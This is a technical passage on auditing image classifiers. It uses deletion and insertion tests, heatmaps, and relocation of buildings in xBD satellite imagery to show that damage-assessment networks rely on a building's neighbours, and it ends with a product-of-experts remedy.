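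Blacking out random regions of equal area would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the blacking out itself. If, to use invented figures, random patches lowered accuracy from 89 to 87 per cent, the position of the highlighted regions would explain most of the drop to 68.5. If random patches lowered it to 72, the blacking out itself would explain most of the drop. This control takes little computation, since ten random versions of each image need only ten more runs of the network. The random patches should have the same shapes as the real ones, because one long strip may disturb a network differently from many small squares. Even then, the match would be imperfect, because a black strip may stand out more against pale roofs than against a dark river.

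Blurring the region changes the image less abruptly than blacking it out, but it may remove too little information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they replaced deleted pixels with a constant value and started insertion from a blurred image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion from a black image starts far from anything realistic.

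Realistic infilling replaces the region with plausible ground, so the picture stays closer to the training images. However, the software may put back what the researcher wanted to remove. If the middle of a river is missing and both ends are visible, the most plausible filling is more river. If the software instead paints fields over the whole river, a bridge may be left on dry land, and the prediction could change because the scene is odd. Someone has to inspect the edited pictures, and even a good-looking edit can contain traces that a network responds to.

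A third remedy is to delete the highlighted regions from all the training and test images and train a new network, so that the patches are familiar to it. But the new network's performance shows how much information is left in the images, not what the original network used. If submerged streets also reveal a flood, the new network can learn to use them and do well, even if the original relied entirely on rivers. It may also learn from the patches, since river-shaped holes that occur mainly in flood pictures are a cue. Training is also slow. A version of the unrest network for a larger set of images took 321 hours on eight graphics processors.

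### Necessary and sufficient regions

Deletion tests whether a region is necessary for a prediction, meaning that the prediction changes when the region is removed. Insertion tests whether the region is sufficient, meaning that the prediction stays the same when only that region is left. The two results can differ.

The scores below are hypothetical. Two flood classifiers receive the same photograph of a river, some houses and a submerged street, and each raises an alarm if its score is above 0.5. Classifier C responds to a river or a submerged street, while classifier D responds to a river and houses together.

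| What is visible | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Everything except the river | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Only the river | 0.90 | 0.15 |

A river is enough to make C raise an alarm, but C can also raise one without a river. D raises an alarm only when a river appears together with some other cue. An auditor who only erased the river would therefore suspect D and clear C, even though C would raise a false alarm at every calm river.

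Real images can behave like the one in the example. When Klotz and colleagues removed the tenth of the pixels that Grad-CAM rated highest from another farmland image, the score for "agricultural land" was still 0.98. When they kept only that tenth, the score was 0.72. The top tenth was therefore not necessary, though it was enough for a fairly high score on its own. Klotz and colleagues explain that fields repeat across such a scene, so the remaining ones can stand in for those removed. If floodwater covered half the frame, the remaining water could probably stand in for the removed part in the same way.

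The difference between sufficient and necessary regions may also explain why the predictions for some riot images did not change. Score-CAM gives a feature map a high weight if the masked image scores well with little else visible, which is closer to testing whether a region is sufficient. Warnke and Runfola tested whether the regions were necessary. If an image contained two squares that each suggested a riot, Score-CAM could correctly highlight one, and blacking it out would not change the prediction. The researchers also suggest other possible reasons, including features larger than the masked area and spatial relationships that Score-CAM can't capture. Running the network on the highlighted regions alone would have helped to separate these explanations.

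The river region in a flood image also contains floodwater, so only an image of a river within its banks can show whether a river alone is enough for the classifier to predict a flood.

### What lay under the heat

To find out what the network was using, Warnke and Runfola laid a land-use map over the highlighted regions. The map divided land into open space, non-residential areas, roads and four kinds of housing. They judged each category's share of the highlighted regions to be similar to its share of the whole image. They took this as a sign that the network had learned patterns that land-use maps miss.

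The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. One of their measures adds up the differences between the shares, and they tested its average against a value of 3.5. But shares that add up to one can differ by at most 2 in total, so the regions would have passed as similar whatever they contained. The actual average was 0.70, which means that about 35 per cent of a typical region would have to change category to match the whole image. A difference of that size could be ordinary, because a small region seldom has the same mix as a square kilometre. In an image that is half roads and half housing, a small patch of housing alone gives a difference of 1. This comparison also lacked random regions of equal area, so the result shows neither similarity nor difference.

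In one riot image with several road junctions, Score-CAM highlighted only one, and blacking out the highlighted area changed the prediction to "non-riot". The researchers could not explain why this junction mattered and the others did not, and results from individual images are hard to generalise.

Warnke's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Using Deep Learning and XAI to Understand Global Conflict*, grouped the network's internal responses and found more recognisable categories, including open gathering spaces near stadiums, markets and religious sites. These are plausible places for a protest, but heat on a river is also persuasive because it seems plausible. In earlier heatmaps from the same project, stadiums had counted towards "non-riot", so knowing which object is highlighted doesn't even establish which answer it supports.

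The names given to the highlighted regions are also more precise than the heatmaps. In the last layer of a ResNet18, one cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or roughly 100 to 130 metres on the ground at this resolution. Warnke reports that the critical cues are typically 30 to 40 metres across, so a single cell could contain a market, part of a square and the road between them, and blacking it out would remove all three. To find out which one the network depends on, a researcher would have to remove a single object, such as one building, without changing its surroundings.

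## Pasting one damaged building into an intact scene

To change one building and leave its surroundings alone, a researcher needs images with every building already outlined and labeled by condition. The largest satellite collection of this kind is xBD (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019). It covers 19 disasters, including floods, wildfires, earthquakes and tornadoes, and shows each place before and after the event.

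Annotators outlined the buildings on the earlier image, because a disaster can change a building's outline or remove the building. They then laid the outlines over the later image and graded the damage. Experts from NASA, the US emergency agency FEMA and the California Air National Guard checked random samples and found 2 to 3 per cent of the grades wrong.

Papers usually give the size of xBD as 850,736 buildings. But the xBD paper's breakdown by damage grade, including unclassified buildings, adds up to 425,368, exactly half. The larger number probably counts each building twice, once in the image from before the disaster and once in the image from after. About three quarters of the graded buildings have no damage.

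The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a technology office of the US Defense Department, built a contest called xView2 on this dataset and offered $150,000 in prizes, as SpaceNews reported. DIU's *xView Challenge Series* reports more than 2,000 submissions and a winning model that improved on the government's baseline by 266 per cent. Emergency services have since used the top entries after wildfires in California and Australia. But the baseline was easy to beat, since the one Gupta and colleagues published recognised fewer than 1 in 200 of the buildings with major damage.

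Each entry had to locate the buildings and grade their damage, and the organisers scored both tasks pixel by pixel. The test images showed other parts of the disasters in the training images, so the contest did not test entries on a new disaster.

### A damage grade can depend on the surroundings

Gupta and colleagues worked with several US agencies to develop the Joint Damage Scale, a common scale for all these disasters. The table groups its criteria by where an annotator has to look.

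| Grade | Signs on the building | Signs around the building |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No structural damage, damaged shingles or burn marks | No water |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, parts of the roof missing, or visible cracks | Water around it, or a volcanic flow nearby |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or the roof | "Surrounded by water/mud", or a volcanic flow encroaching on it |
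| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered at least partly with water or mud, or gone | None |

A house with a perfect roof counts as having major damage if it stands in muddy water, so a network has to use the house's surroundings to grade it correctly. After a tornado, relying on the surroundings could cause a mistake, because one house may survive on a street of wreckage. xBD contains buildings of both kinds.

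The annotators also outlined visible floodwater as a separate feature. They counted only water where they would not normally expect any, and left out rivers, lakes and ponds. As with FloodNet's annotations, an auditor could use these outlines to measure how much of the heat falls on floodwater.

The two middle grades are hard to tell apart because the scale lists "water surrounding structure" under minor damage and a building surrounded by water under major damage. Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by merging grades. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) counts minor damage as undamaged, and major damage and destroyed as damaged. This simplifies the task for most disasters, but for flooded houses it puts the line between damaged and undamaged at the vaguest boundary on the scale.

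### How the composites were made

In *xFBD*, Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked whether the leading contest entries graded each building by its own appearance or by the area around it. They had noticed that these networks tended to give whole groups of neighbouring buildings the same grade. The contest's scoring did not discourage this, because a single patch of "destroyed" over ten destroyed houses gets nearly all the pixels right.

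Their test used images of Palu, Indonesia, from before and after the 2018 earthquake and tsunami. They cut one damaged building out of the later image of a neighbourhood and pasted it over the same building in the earlier image, so that only that building looked damaged. They repeated this for other buildings and produced 8,027 composites from 131 source images.

They pasted the buildings with Poisson blending, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the patch while matching its edge to the new surroundings. Write $g$ for the damaged building's original pixels, $t$ for the scene that receives it, $\Omega$ for the area of the patch and $f$ for the blended result. The method finds

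$$\min_f \iint_\Omega |\nabla f - \nabla g|^2 \quad \text{with } f = t \text{ on the edge of } \Omega$$

Suppose a row of pixels across the damaged roof has brightness values of 100, 130, 70 and 100, where the 70 is a hole. If the new surroundings have a brightness of 60, the blended row becomes 60, 90, 30 and 60. The hole is still 60 units darker than the brightest part of the roof, and the pasted patch has no sharp edge at its border.

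The networks also needed a "before" picture for comparison. Melamed and colleagues obtained a second picture of Palu from another date before the disaster, so shadows, light and vegetation differed across the whole scene, as they do in real pairs. If they had reused the first picture, the two images would have been identical except for the pasted building, and simple subtraction would have revealed it.

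A new "before" picture could confuse a network, so the researchers tested the fourth-placed contest entry on it, paired with the real pictures from after the disaster. The score for destroyed buildings fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and the score for major damage rose from 0.18 to 0.22. The substitution made little difference to the damage grades, but a score of 0.22 is a weak basis for conclusions about major damage.

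### What an F1 score measures

These scores are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of success. Precision is the share of the pixels marked "destroyed" that really belong to destroyed buildings, and recall is the share of the destroyed buildings' pixels that the network marked. With $TP$ for correctly marked pixels, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed pixels,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

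Suppose destroyed buildings cover 100 pixels, and a network marks 50 pixels as destroyed, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall 0.4 and its F1 score 0.53. The F1 score lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a network can't make up for missing most of the damage by being right about the pixels it does mark. Accuracy would be misleading. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a model that answered "no damage" for every building in xBD would be about 75 per cent accurate, but its F1 score for destroyed buildings would be zero.

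Melamed and colleagues ran the five leading entries on the composites:

| Place in the contest | Contest score on ordinary xBD images | F1, no damage (composites) | F1, major damage (composites) | F1, destroyed (composites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
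| Fifth | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The fourth-placed entry scored 0.70 for destroyed buildings on real scenes from Palu and 0.07 on the composites. Part of this drop comes from how the F1 score is calculated. A network that always finds 70 per cent of the destroyed pixels and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the others would score 0.81 on a scene with 1,000 destroyed and 1,000 intact pixels, but only 0.38 on a scene with 20 destroyed and 1,980 intact pixels. Each composite contains a single damaged building, so even a few false alarms elsewhere reduce the score a lot.

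Later tests showed that the main problem was missed damage, not false alarms. Guo and colleagues ran seven models on the composites, including the contest's winner, and counted buildings instead of pixels. The winner correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the surrounding buildings as intact but detected only 1.7 per cent of the pasted damaged ones. Detection rates across the seven models ranged from 1 to 6 per cent, so more recent designs have not solved the problem.

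Melamed and colleagues also scored whole buildings, and the best F1 score for destroyed buildings on the composites was 0.01. This result is even worse, but it is weaker evidence of reliance on the surroundings because a network had to separate a building from its neighbours to get credit for it. In the crowded neighbourhoods of Palu, the fourth-placed entry mostly failed to do this on real images too.

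### A "damage heatmap" that explains nothing

Melamed and colleagues' paper includes "damage heatmaps" that readers could easily mistake for Grad-CAM overlays. These maps come from the final stage of the fourth-placed network's damage branch, and the network combines them with its map of building locations to produce its answer. Red marks where the network predicts damage, not what influenced the prediction.

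The damage heatmaps are informative because the researchers compared them across composites, which they made by pasting different damaged buildings into the same intact scene, one at a time. The heatmap changed noticeably only when the largest building was damaged. The network's output stayed almost the same whichever smaller building was damaged.

This counterfactual test shows that damage to a small building hardly affected the output. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the network grades wide areas instead of single buildings, which fits the swathes they had seen. But a network that judged each building separately could produce the same pictures, because a small building has few pixels and its damage could be too small to detect.

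### Hidden damage and traces of the paste

Blending the pasted building into the scene might hide the damage, which would make the networks look worse than they are. It might also leave traces, such as a slight difference in sharpness or a shadow pointing the wrong way, which a network could use to find the building without recognising any damage. These traces are unlikely to explain the low scores, because they would make the building easier to find.

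More seriously for those scores, the blending may have hidden some of the damage. Poisson blending preserves a patch's contrast but not its colour. If smooth brown mud covers the whole site of a destroyed house, the patch has little contrast, and blending it into a lawn turns it roughly the colour of the lawn. The network would then receive an image in which the house is missing but the mud that buried it is not visible.

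The damage scale causes a similar problem. Suppose a building in Palu had an intact roof but was labelled "major damage" because mud surrounded it. The researchers cut out the building along its outline, which left the mud behind. In the composite, the building has an intact roof and clean ground around it but is still labelled "major damage". A network that answered "no damage" would be marked wrong even though the picture shows no damage. Melamed and colleagues say that a version covering all of xBD would need to leave out buildings whose damage is not visible on the roof, as is common in floods. They don't report how many of the Palu buildings this affects.

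To check whether the composites were realistic, they looked for real damaged buildings in otherwise intact scenes. They selected buildings with major damage or worse that had no other damaged building within 50 pixels, then removed by hand any that stood among other signs of destruction, such as flattened forest. Only 45 remained, to which they added 45 undamaged buildings. They ran the fourth-placed network on all 90, first as it was and then after further training on the composites.

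| F1 score on the 90 buildings | Original network | After training on composites |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.696 | 0.661 |
| Major damage | 0.000 | 0.508 |
| Destroyed | 0.000 | 0.192 |

The zeros in the first column are the most persuasive result in the paper. Nobody had pasted these damaged buildings into another scene, so pasting can't explain why the network missed them. The score of 0.696 for "no damage" is also close to the 0.67 a network would get by calling all 90 buildings undamaged, if the damaged and undamaged buildings cover equal areas.

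The second column is harder to interpret. Melamed and colleagues take the improvement to mean that the composites are a good proxy for real isolated damage. But with 45 buildings, the results are imprecise. If a network found 23 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 37 to 65 per cent. The researchers also scored pixels, so a few large roofs could account for much of the gain.

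The training may also have taught the network a new shortcut. In every composite, only the damaged building comes from the picture taken after the disaster. A network could learn to recognise that picture by its sharpness or shadows and call anything from it damaged. The 45 real damaged buildings also came from pictures taken after the disaster, while the 45 undamaged ones came from xFBD, where the scenery dates from before it. If the researchers took the undamaged buildings from the composites, the date of the picture separates the two groups as well as the damage does. The street-view pictures from Florida had the same problem, because every undamaged example dated from one day.

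Pasting undamaged buildings from the later picture in the same way would have shown whether the network was reacting to the paste or the date rather than to damage. Melamed and colleagues say that blending artefacts need more research. Guo and colleagues later found that a network trained on composites detected 88 per cent of the pasted buildings but did not improve on real buildings that differ from their neighbours.

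In another experiment, Melamed and colleagues tested whether a roof alone contains enough information to judge damage. They cut each xBD building out along its outline and trained a simple classifier on the before and after cut-outs. Its F1 score for major damage was 0.47, compared with 0.32 for the fifth-placed contest entry, but for destroyed buildings it was 0.36, compared with 0.40. The classifier had an advantage because it was given the outlines, while the contest entry had to find the buildings itself. It still did worse on destroyed buildings, perhaps because the debris had spread beyond the outline. The roof is clearly informative, but the experiment used ordinary xBD images, so it can't show whether the damage was still visible after blending.

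### Would another picture give the same grade?

All these scores treat the labels as correct. Experts found an error rate of only 2 to 3 per cent in xBD, but they were checking grades based on satellite images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a building's grade changes when people see it in sharper drone images. One pixel covers 30 to 80 centimetres of ground in the satellite images and 2 to 5 centimetres in the drone images.

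Drone and satellite damage grades disagreed for 29.02 per cent of 15,814 buildings compared after hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The drone grades came from *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), a dataset that also uses the Joint Damage Scale. For the satellite grades, 83 annotators labelled the same building outlines in satellite images without seeing the drone pictures, and reviewers then checked every building.

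That figure is the lowest of four. Satellites had photographed the average building about twice, so the result depends on which picture is used. Manzini and colleagues got 29 per cent by choosing a satellite picture whose grade matched the drone's wherever they could. The disagreement was 32 per cent with the satellite picture taken closest in time to the drone flight, and 36 per cent with deliberately mismatched pictures. Grades from two satellite pictures of the same building differed in only 7.4 per cent of cases, so inconsistency between satellite grades can't account for most of the disagreement between drone and satellite.

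The satellite annotators mostly graded damage lower than the drone annotators did. Among buildings with minor damage in the drone pictures, they graded about 30 per cent more as undamaged than as minor. The number of destroyed buildings differed by only 3 to 5 per cent between the two sources. Similar totals don't guarantee that both groups of annotators marked the same buildings as destroyed, but they make label disagreement an unlikely explanation for the contest entries' failure on destroyed buildings. Label disagreement could explain more of the failure on major damage.

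The 29 per cent figure can't be taken as xBD's error rate, because the satellite grades were new, all three disasters were hurricanes, and nobody compared either set of grades with inspections on the ground. Grades based on the sharper images can also be wrong. Manzini and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Laura, people misjudged damage in drone images, and repairable houses were demolished as a result.

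A sharper picture also doesn't determine what a grade should describe. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) found that researchers define the task in several incompatible ways. Some networks decide whether a small image contains a damaged building, some grade every pixel, and others find each building and grade it separately. Cioppa and colleagues prefer grading each building separately. Under that definition, one patch of "destroyed" across a whole street would no longer count as a good answer.

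They also want systems to work without an earlier picture, because emergency services often don't have a recent one. The surroundings then become more important, for instance when a house has vanished from its plot.

Even separate grades can include information about neighbouring buildings. Some emergency maps use the grade "possibly damaged", and Cioppa and colleagues explain that analysts may assign it because debris lies nearby or a neighbouring building is damaged. A network trained on such grades could therefore learn to use damage next door, and heat on a neighbour's rubble would be consistent with a correct answer even if the house itself were undamaged.

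## Moving real buildings into new neighbourhoods

The composites from Palu left doubts because blending had altered the pasted buildings, which may have made their damage hard to see, and because every scene came from one town. In a preprint, Guo and colleagues moved buildings from across xBD's test set into new surroundings without changing the buildings' pixels. They first checked how well networks grade real buildings that differ from their neighbours.

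Guo and colleagues tested nine networks from eight published methods, including the winner of the xView2 contest. Seven find the buildings themselves, while the other two receive each building's outline. Hasan and Yeum (2026), in *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, designed one of those two, KR-GAT, to pass information between neighbouring buildings. For networks that grade pixels, Guo and colleagues averaged the probabilities inside each building outline from the dataset and took the most probable grade. Merging two houses into one therefore didn't lower a network's score, although it did in the whole-building scores for Palu.

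### Buildings unlike their neighbours

The researchers counted two buildings as neighbours if their centres lay within 64 pixels of each other, usually about 30 metres. They then sorted all 53,850 test buildings into groups.

| Group | Definition | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of the neighbours have the same grade | 43,056 |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of the neighbours damaged | 704 |
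| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of the neighbours damaged | 544 |
| Level-discordant | Damaged, with at least 25% of the neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same grade | 694 |
| Mixed | None of the above | 2,216 |
| Without neighbours | No other building within 64 pixels | 6,636 |

A destroyed house counts as "isolated damaged" if its eight neighbours are all intact, "concordant" if seven of them are also destroyed, and "level-discordant" if six have minor damage and two are intact.

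The isolated and level-discordant buildings make up only 3.6 per cent of the test set, so an overall score says very little about them.

The nine networks performed similarly overall, with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four grades, ranging from 0.786 to 0.822. They graded 94 to 96 per cent of the concordant buildings correctly. But they detected only 50 to 68 per cent of the isolated damaged buildings, even though any damage grade counted as a detection, and correctly classified 57 to 78 per cent of the isolated intact buildings.

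A network can detect more isolated damage by labelling more buildings as damaged, so Guo and colleagues also averaged the two rates. Labelling every building as damaged gives an average of 0.5, and the networks reached 0.61 to 0.67. The contest winner had the highest macro-F1 but came fifth on this average.

The two networks that receive outlines averaged 0.67, barely better than the best of the others, so knowing which building to judge is apparently not the main difficulty. Melamed and colleagues got a similar result on their composites with Mask R-CNN, a network that separates objects before classifying them. Its F1 score for locating separate buildings was 0.21, compared with 0.04 for the fourth-placed contest entry, but its whole-building score for destroyed buildings was still zero.

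These rates don't yet prove that the networks base their predictions on neighbouring buildings. Isolated damage may be harder to see, and some of it may be mislabelled. If 40,000 of the test buildings are intact and annotators wrongly marked 1 in 200 of them as damaged, that adds 200 false cases, most of them on intact streets. They would make up more than a quarter of the 704 isolated damaged buildings, and a network that correctly classified them as intact would be scored as wrong. This error rate is invented, but it is well below the 2 to 3 per cent that experts found in xBD.

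### The relocation test

Moving a building avoids most of these problems, because the researchers can start with buildings whose damage is easy to recognise in the original place. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 500 damaged and 500 intact buildings from the concordant group.
2. They cut out each building with a rim of 4 pixels, or about 2 metres, from both the earlier and the later image.
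3. They looked for open ground in another test image, with at least four labelled buildings within 64 pixels. For a damaged building, all of these had to be intact. For an intact building, all of them had to have major damage or worse.
4. They pasted the cut-out onto the open ground in both images, without blending and at least 2 pixels from any other building.
5. They ran the networks and counted a building as "called damaged" if the probabilities of the three damage grades added up to more than 0.5.

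Every network received the same buildings at the same sites. The table compares the moved buildings with the real isolated ones. The results for moved buildings leave out floods.

| Network | Real isolated damaged buildings called damaged | Damaged buildings called damaged after moving among intact ones | Real isolated intact buildings called damaged | Intact buildings called damaged after moving among damaged ones |
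|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS (ResNet-101) | 50% | 16% | 25% | 82% |
| ChangeOS (Swin-T) | 57% | 17% | 25% | 76% |
| xView2 winner | 60% | 20% | 29% | 87% |
| ChangeStar | 65% | 11% | 43% | 86% |
| Strong Baseline | 68% | 21% | 39% | 78% |
| DisasterAdaptiveNet | 65% | 23% | 38% | 73% |
| MambaBDA | 61% | 16% | 29% | 78% |
| Damage-TriageFormer | 63% | Not given | 29% | Not given |
| KR-GAT | 56% | Not given | 22% | Not given |

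The networks still classified only 11 to 23 per cent of the damaged buildings as damaged once these stood among intact ones. When intact buildings were placed among damaged ones, the networks classified 73 to 87 per cent of them as damaged. These effects are large compared with the sampling error. Even if leaving out floods reduced the sample to 400 buildings, the margin of error on a rate of 20 per cent would be only about 4 percentage points.

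Guo and colleagues write that moving the buildings changes every model's decisions, and their conclusion extends this to models that take the outline as input. But their tables contain no relocation results for the two models of that kind, so the published results support the claim for only seven of the nine networks. The missing result for KR-GAT would be especially interesting, because KR-GAT is the network built to use a building's neighbours.

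The networks did much worse on moved buildings than on real isolated ones. One likely reason is that up to a quarter of a real isolated building's neighbours may be damaged, whereas damaged buildings were moved to sites with only intact neighbours. Debris beyond the 2-metre rim also stayed behind. The two tests also use different rules for counting a building as damaged. If a network gives "no damage" a probability of 0.4 and each of the three damage grades 0.2, the most probable grade is "no damage", but the relocation test counts the building as damaged. The looser rule makes the low rates for moved damaged buildings more striking, but it may slightly inflate the 73 to 87 per cent.

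In another variant, the researchers removed the building by inpainting, which fills the gap realistically, and kept only the damaged surroundings. The networks gave 56 to 89 per cent of the empty sites a damage grade. The surroundings alone were therefore often sufficient for a damage grade, in the sense of the insertion test.

This variant is weaker evidence than moving the building. A site without a building has no correct grade, but the scoring still used the classifier's highest-scoring grade, and "destroyed" on xBD's scale includes buildings that are no longer there. Inpainting software may also have filled the gap with rubble. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) avoided learned inpainting for this reason in *Noise or Signal*, a study of how image backgrounds influence object recognition. They warn that such software might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

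### Did the pasting itself confuse the networks?

As a control, Guo and colleagues trained a network on images that show almost nothing but the building. They cropped each image closely around the building's outline, blacked out everything more than 4 pixels outside it, and enlarged the crop. This network classified 90 to 91 per cent of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, but only 4 to 5 per cent of the moved intact ones. The damage was therefore still visible after the move, whereas this was uncertain for the blended buildings in Palu.

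The control is incomplete because the tight-crop network's input is nearly the same before and after the move. The researchers pasted each building with a 4-pixel rim, and this network sees only the building and that rim. The other networks also see beyond the edge of the paste, so a visible seam could have disturbed them.

Seams can hardly explain the whole result, because the errors went in opposite directions. If seams looked like damage, the networks would have classified more of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, but they classified very few that way. A seam might still make a network base its classification on the surrounding scene instead of the pasted patch.

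Xiao and colleagues used a control that deals with this better. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and vehicles out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from random classes, and also onto backgrounds from the same class, such as a dog onto the background of another dog picture. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so comparing them shows the effect of a misleading background.

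| Network | Original images | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes in the test | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both networks lost about 20 percentage points in total. The misleading background accounts for only 6 of those points in the network trained on all of ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, compared with 14 in the other network.

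The equivalent control for buildings would move a damaged building into a different damaged neighbourhood. Guo and colleagues don't report this control, or how often the networks called the same buildings damaged in their original places. They also don't say whether the new site had to be from the same disaster. A burnt house from California could have ended up among roofs in Mexico City, in different light, and that mismatch might have affected the classifications as well as the state of the neighbouring buildings. The main conclusion is convincing because the effect is large and appears in both directions, but without the control the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

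### What remains without the neighbours

The tight-crop network can't infer a building's damage from its neighbours, yet it still missed 38 to 46 per cent of the real isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in the concordant group. So the neighbourhood shortcut is not the only cause of the failures. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is too rare in the training data, with 4,742 examples, and may look different from the wide fields of debris around concordant destroyed buildings. Wrong labels could also contribute.

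Comparing the tight-crop network with an otherwise similar one that sees a 32-pixel margin around the building shows how much this second cause matters. The network with the margin detected 58 per cent of the real isolated damaged buildings and the tight-crop network 57 per cent, so removing the neighbours didn't help to find isolated damage. It did help with intact buildings on damaged streets, where the share recognised as intact rose from 75 to 84 per cent. For these two networks, seeing the neighbours therefore led mainly to false alarms on real buildings. Missed damage seems to have more to do with how the damage looks and how rarely it occurs alone.

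### Floods, and neighbours as honest evidence

The relocation results exclude floods because xBD's scale counts water around a house as damage, so moving a house can change its correct damage label.

Removing the surroundings by using the tight crop instead of the wider one lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on flood events and by only 0.01 on the others. The effect in floods may be larger than 0.09, because the tight crop's 2-metre rim still shows some of the water against the walls.

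Mud and volcanic flows can cause the same problem outside floods. If the researchers moved an intact house onto mud left by the tsunami in Palu, "major damage" would arguably be the correct label. Some of the 73 to 87 per cent may therefore not be errors, and Guo and colleagues don't break the figure down by type of disaster. But the loss of only 0.01 outside floods suggests that such labels are too rare to explain most of the figure.

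Even when the scale doesn't mention the surroundings, neighbours can be useful evidence, because one storm or fire usually damages many buildings at once. Hasan and Yeum measured this clustering with Moran's $I$. Write $s_i$ for the damage grade of building $i$ from 0 to 3, $\bar{s}$ for the average grade, $n$ for the number of buildings, and $w_{ij}$ for a weight that is positive only if buildings $i$ and $j$ are neighbours:

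$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}(s_i-\bar{s})(s_j-\bar{s})}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

In a row of four houses where each house's neighbours are the ones next door, all with a weight of 1, grades of 3, 3, 0, 0 give an $I$ of about 0.33, and grades of 3, 0, 3, 0 give −1. In xBD's test images, the average $I$ was 0.57 for wildfires and 0.20 for floods, but in the training images it was 0.33 for wildfires and 0.36 for floods. How much a house's neighbours reveal about its grade can therefore change from one set of images to the next, even for the same type of disaster.

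KR-GAT examines a close crop of each building, then lets up to 16 nearby buildings influence the result. It learns how quickly that influence should fade with distance for each type of disaster. Hasan and Yeum trained it repeatedly, each time holding out one disaster for testing. Macro-F1 rose from 0.433 with the crops alone to 0.503 with the neighbours added. A standard graph network, which doesn't learn how influence fades with distance, reached 0.453.

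These are held-out events, so the result is good evidence that information about neighbouring buildings can help beyond the training data. But the score covers all buildings, and most match their neighbours, so it can't show whether predictions also improved for those that don't. Hasan and Yeum warn that forcing neighbours to agree introduces bias when damage is only weakly clustered.

Their experiment also shows that a network can make clustered errors without copying the neighbours, so the swathes of identical grades that Melamed and colleagues had noticed do not prove copying. Proving it takes a test such as relocation. The network that saw only crops exchanged no information between buildings, yet its errors were clustered in space, with a Moran's $I$ of 0.248. Hasan and Yeum presume that the cause is conditions that neighbouring buildings share, such as the lighting or the strength of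 the storm.

### One heatmap beside the behavioural test

Guo and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for one destroyed building on an otherwise intact street. They compared the tight-crop network with two networks whose input includes a 32-pixel margin, one trained normally and the other trained on images with swapped surroundings.

| Network | Answer | Share of the heat on the building |
|---|---|---|
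| Wide crop, ordinary training | No damage | 1% |
| Wide crop, trained with swapped surroundings | Destroyed | 70% |
| Tight crop | Destroyed | 83% |

The researchers interpret this as a shift of evidence from the neighbours to the building. This is reasonable, mainly because the relocation test had already shown that the surroundings can change a network's answer. Without that test, the overlay would look appealing but give the interpretation little support. It shows only one building, and nobody knows how typical that building is.

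The percentages are also not all directly comparable. Each heatmap explains the grade that the network chose, so the 1 per cent refers to evidence for "no damage" and the other two figures refer to evidence for "destroyed". The tight crop is blacked out beyond the rim, which leaves little else for its heat to fall on. A building 20 pixels wide and 20 high fills about 6 per cent of a crop with 32-pixel margins on every side, but about 31 per cent of the tight crop, which has 8-pixel margins. Heat spread evenly over each crop would produce the same difference. The fair comparison is between the two wide-crop networks, because they received the same picture.

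Xiao and colleagues similarly found that their network's heatmaps covered more of the object after training on objects with random backgrounds. They show this for two images, but they also measured how the network's behaviour changed. Given only a background, the retrained network was right 15 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the original network on random backgrounds, but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

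### A remedy that adds evidence from the building

Guo and colleagues combined each of the nine networks, without retraining it, with two smaller networks they call experts. The tight-crop expert is the network from the control. The swap-trained expert takes the wide crop as input, but in half of its training examples the researchers replaced the surroundings with those of another building from the same disaster and kept the original label. Half of these donor buildings were damaged, so intact houses appeared on ruined streets and damaged houses on intact ones. This makes the surroundings a poor predictor of the label. The researchers blended the edges and varied the width of the rim between 2 and 12 pixels, so that the expert could not detect swaps from a fixed seam. They also trained it on isolated and level-discordant buildings five times as often as on the others.

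The final answer comes from a product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities of the three networks for each grade. With $p_k(c \mid x)$ for the probability that network $k$ gives to grade $c$ for building $x$, the chosen grade is

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log p_k(c \mid x)$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. A simplified example with two grades shows why this differs from taking an average:

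| | No damage | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Existing network | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tight-crop expert | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Swap-trained expert | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Product | 0.011 | 0.020 |

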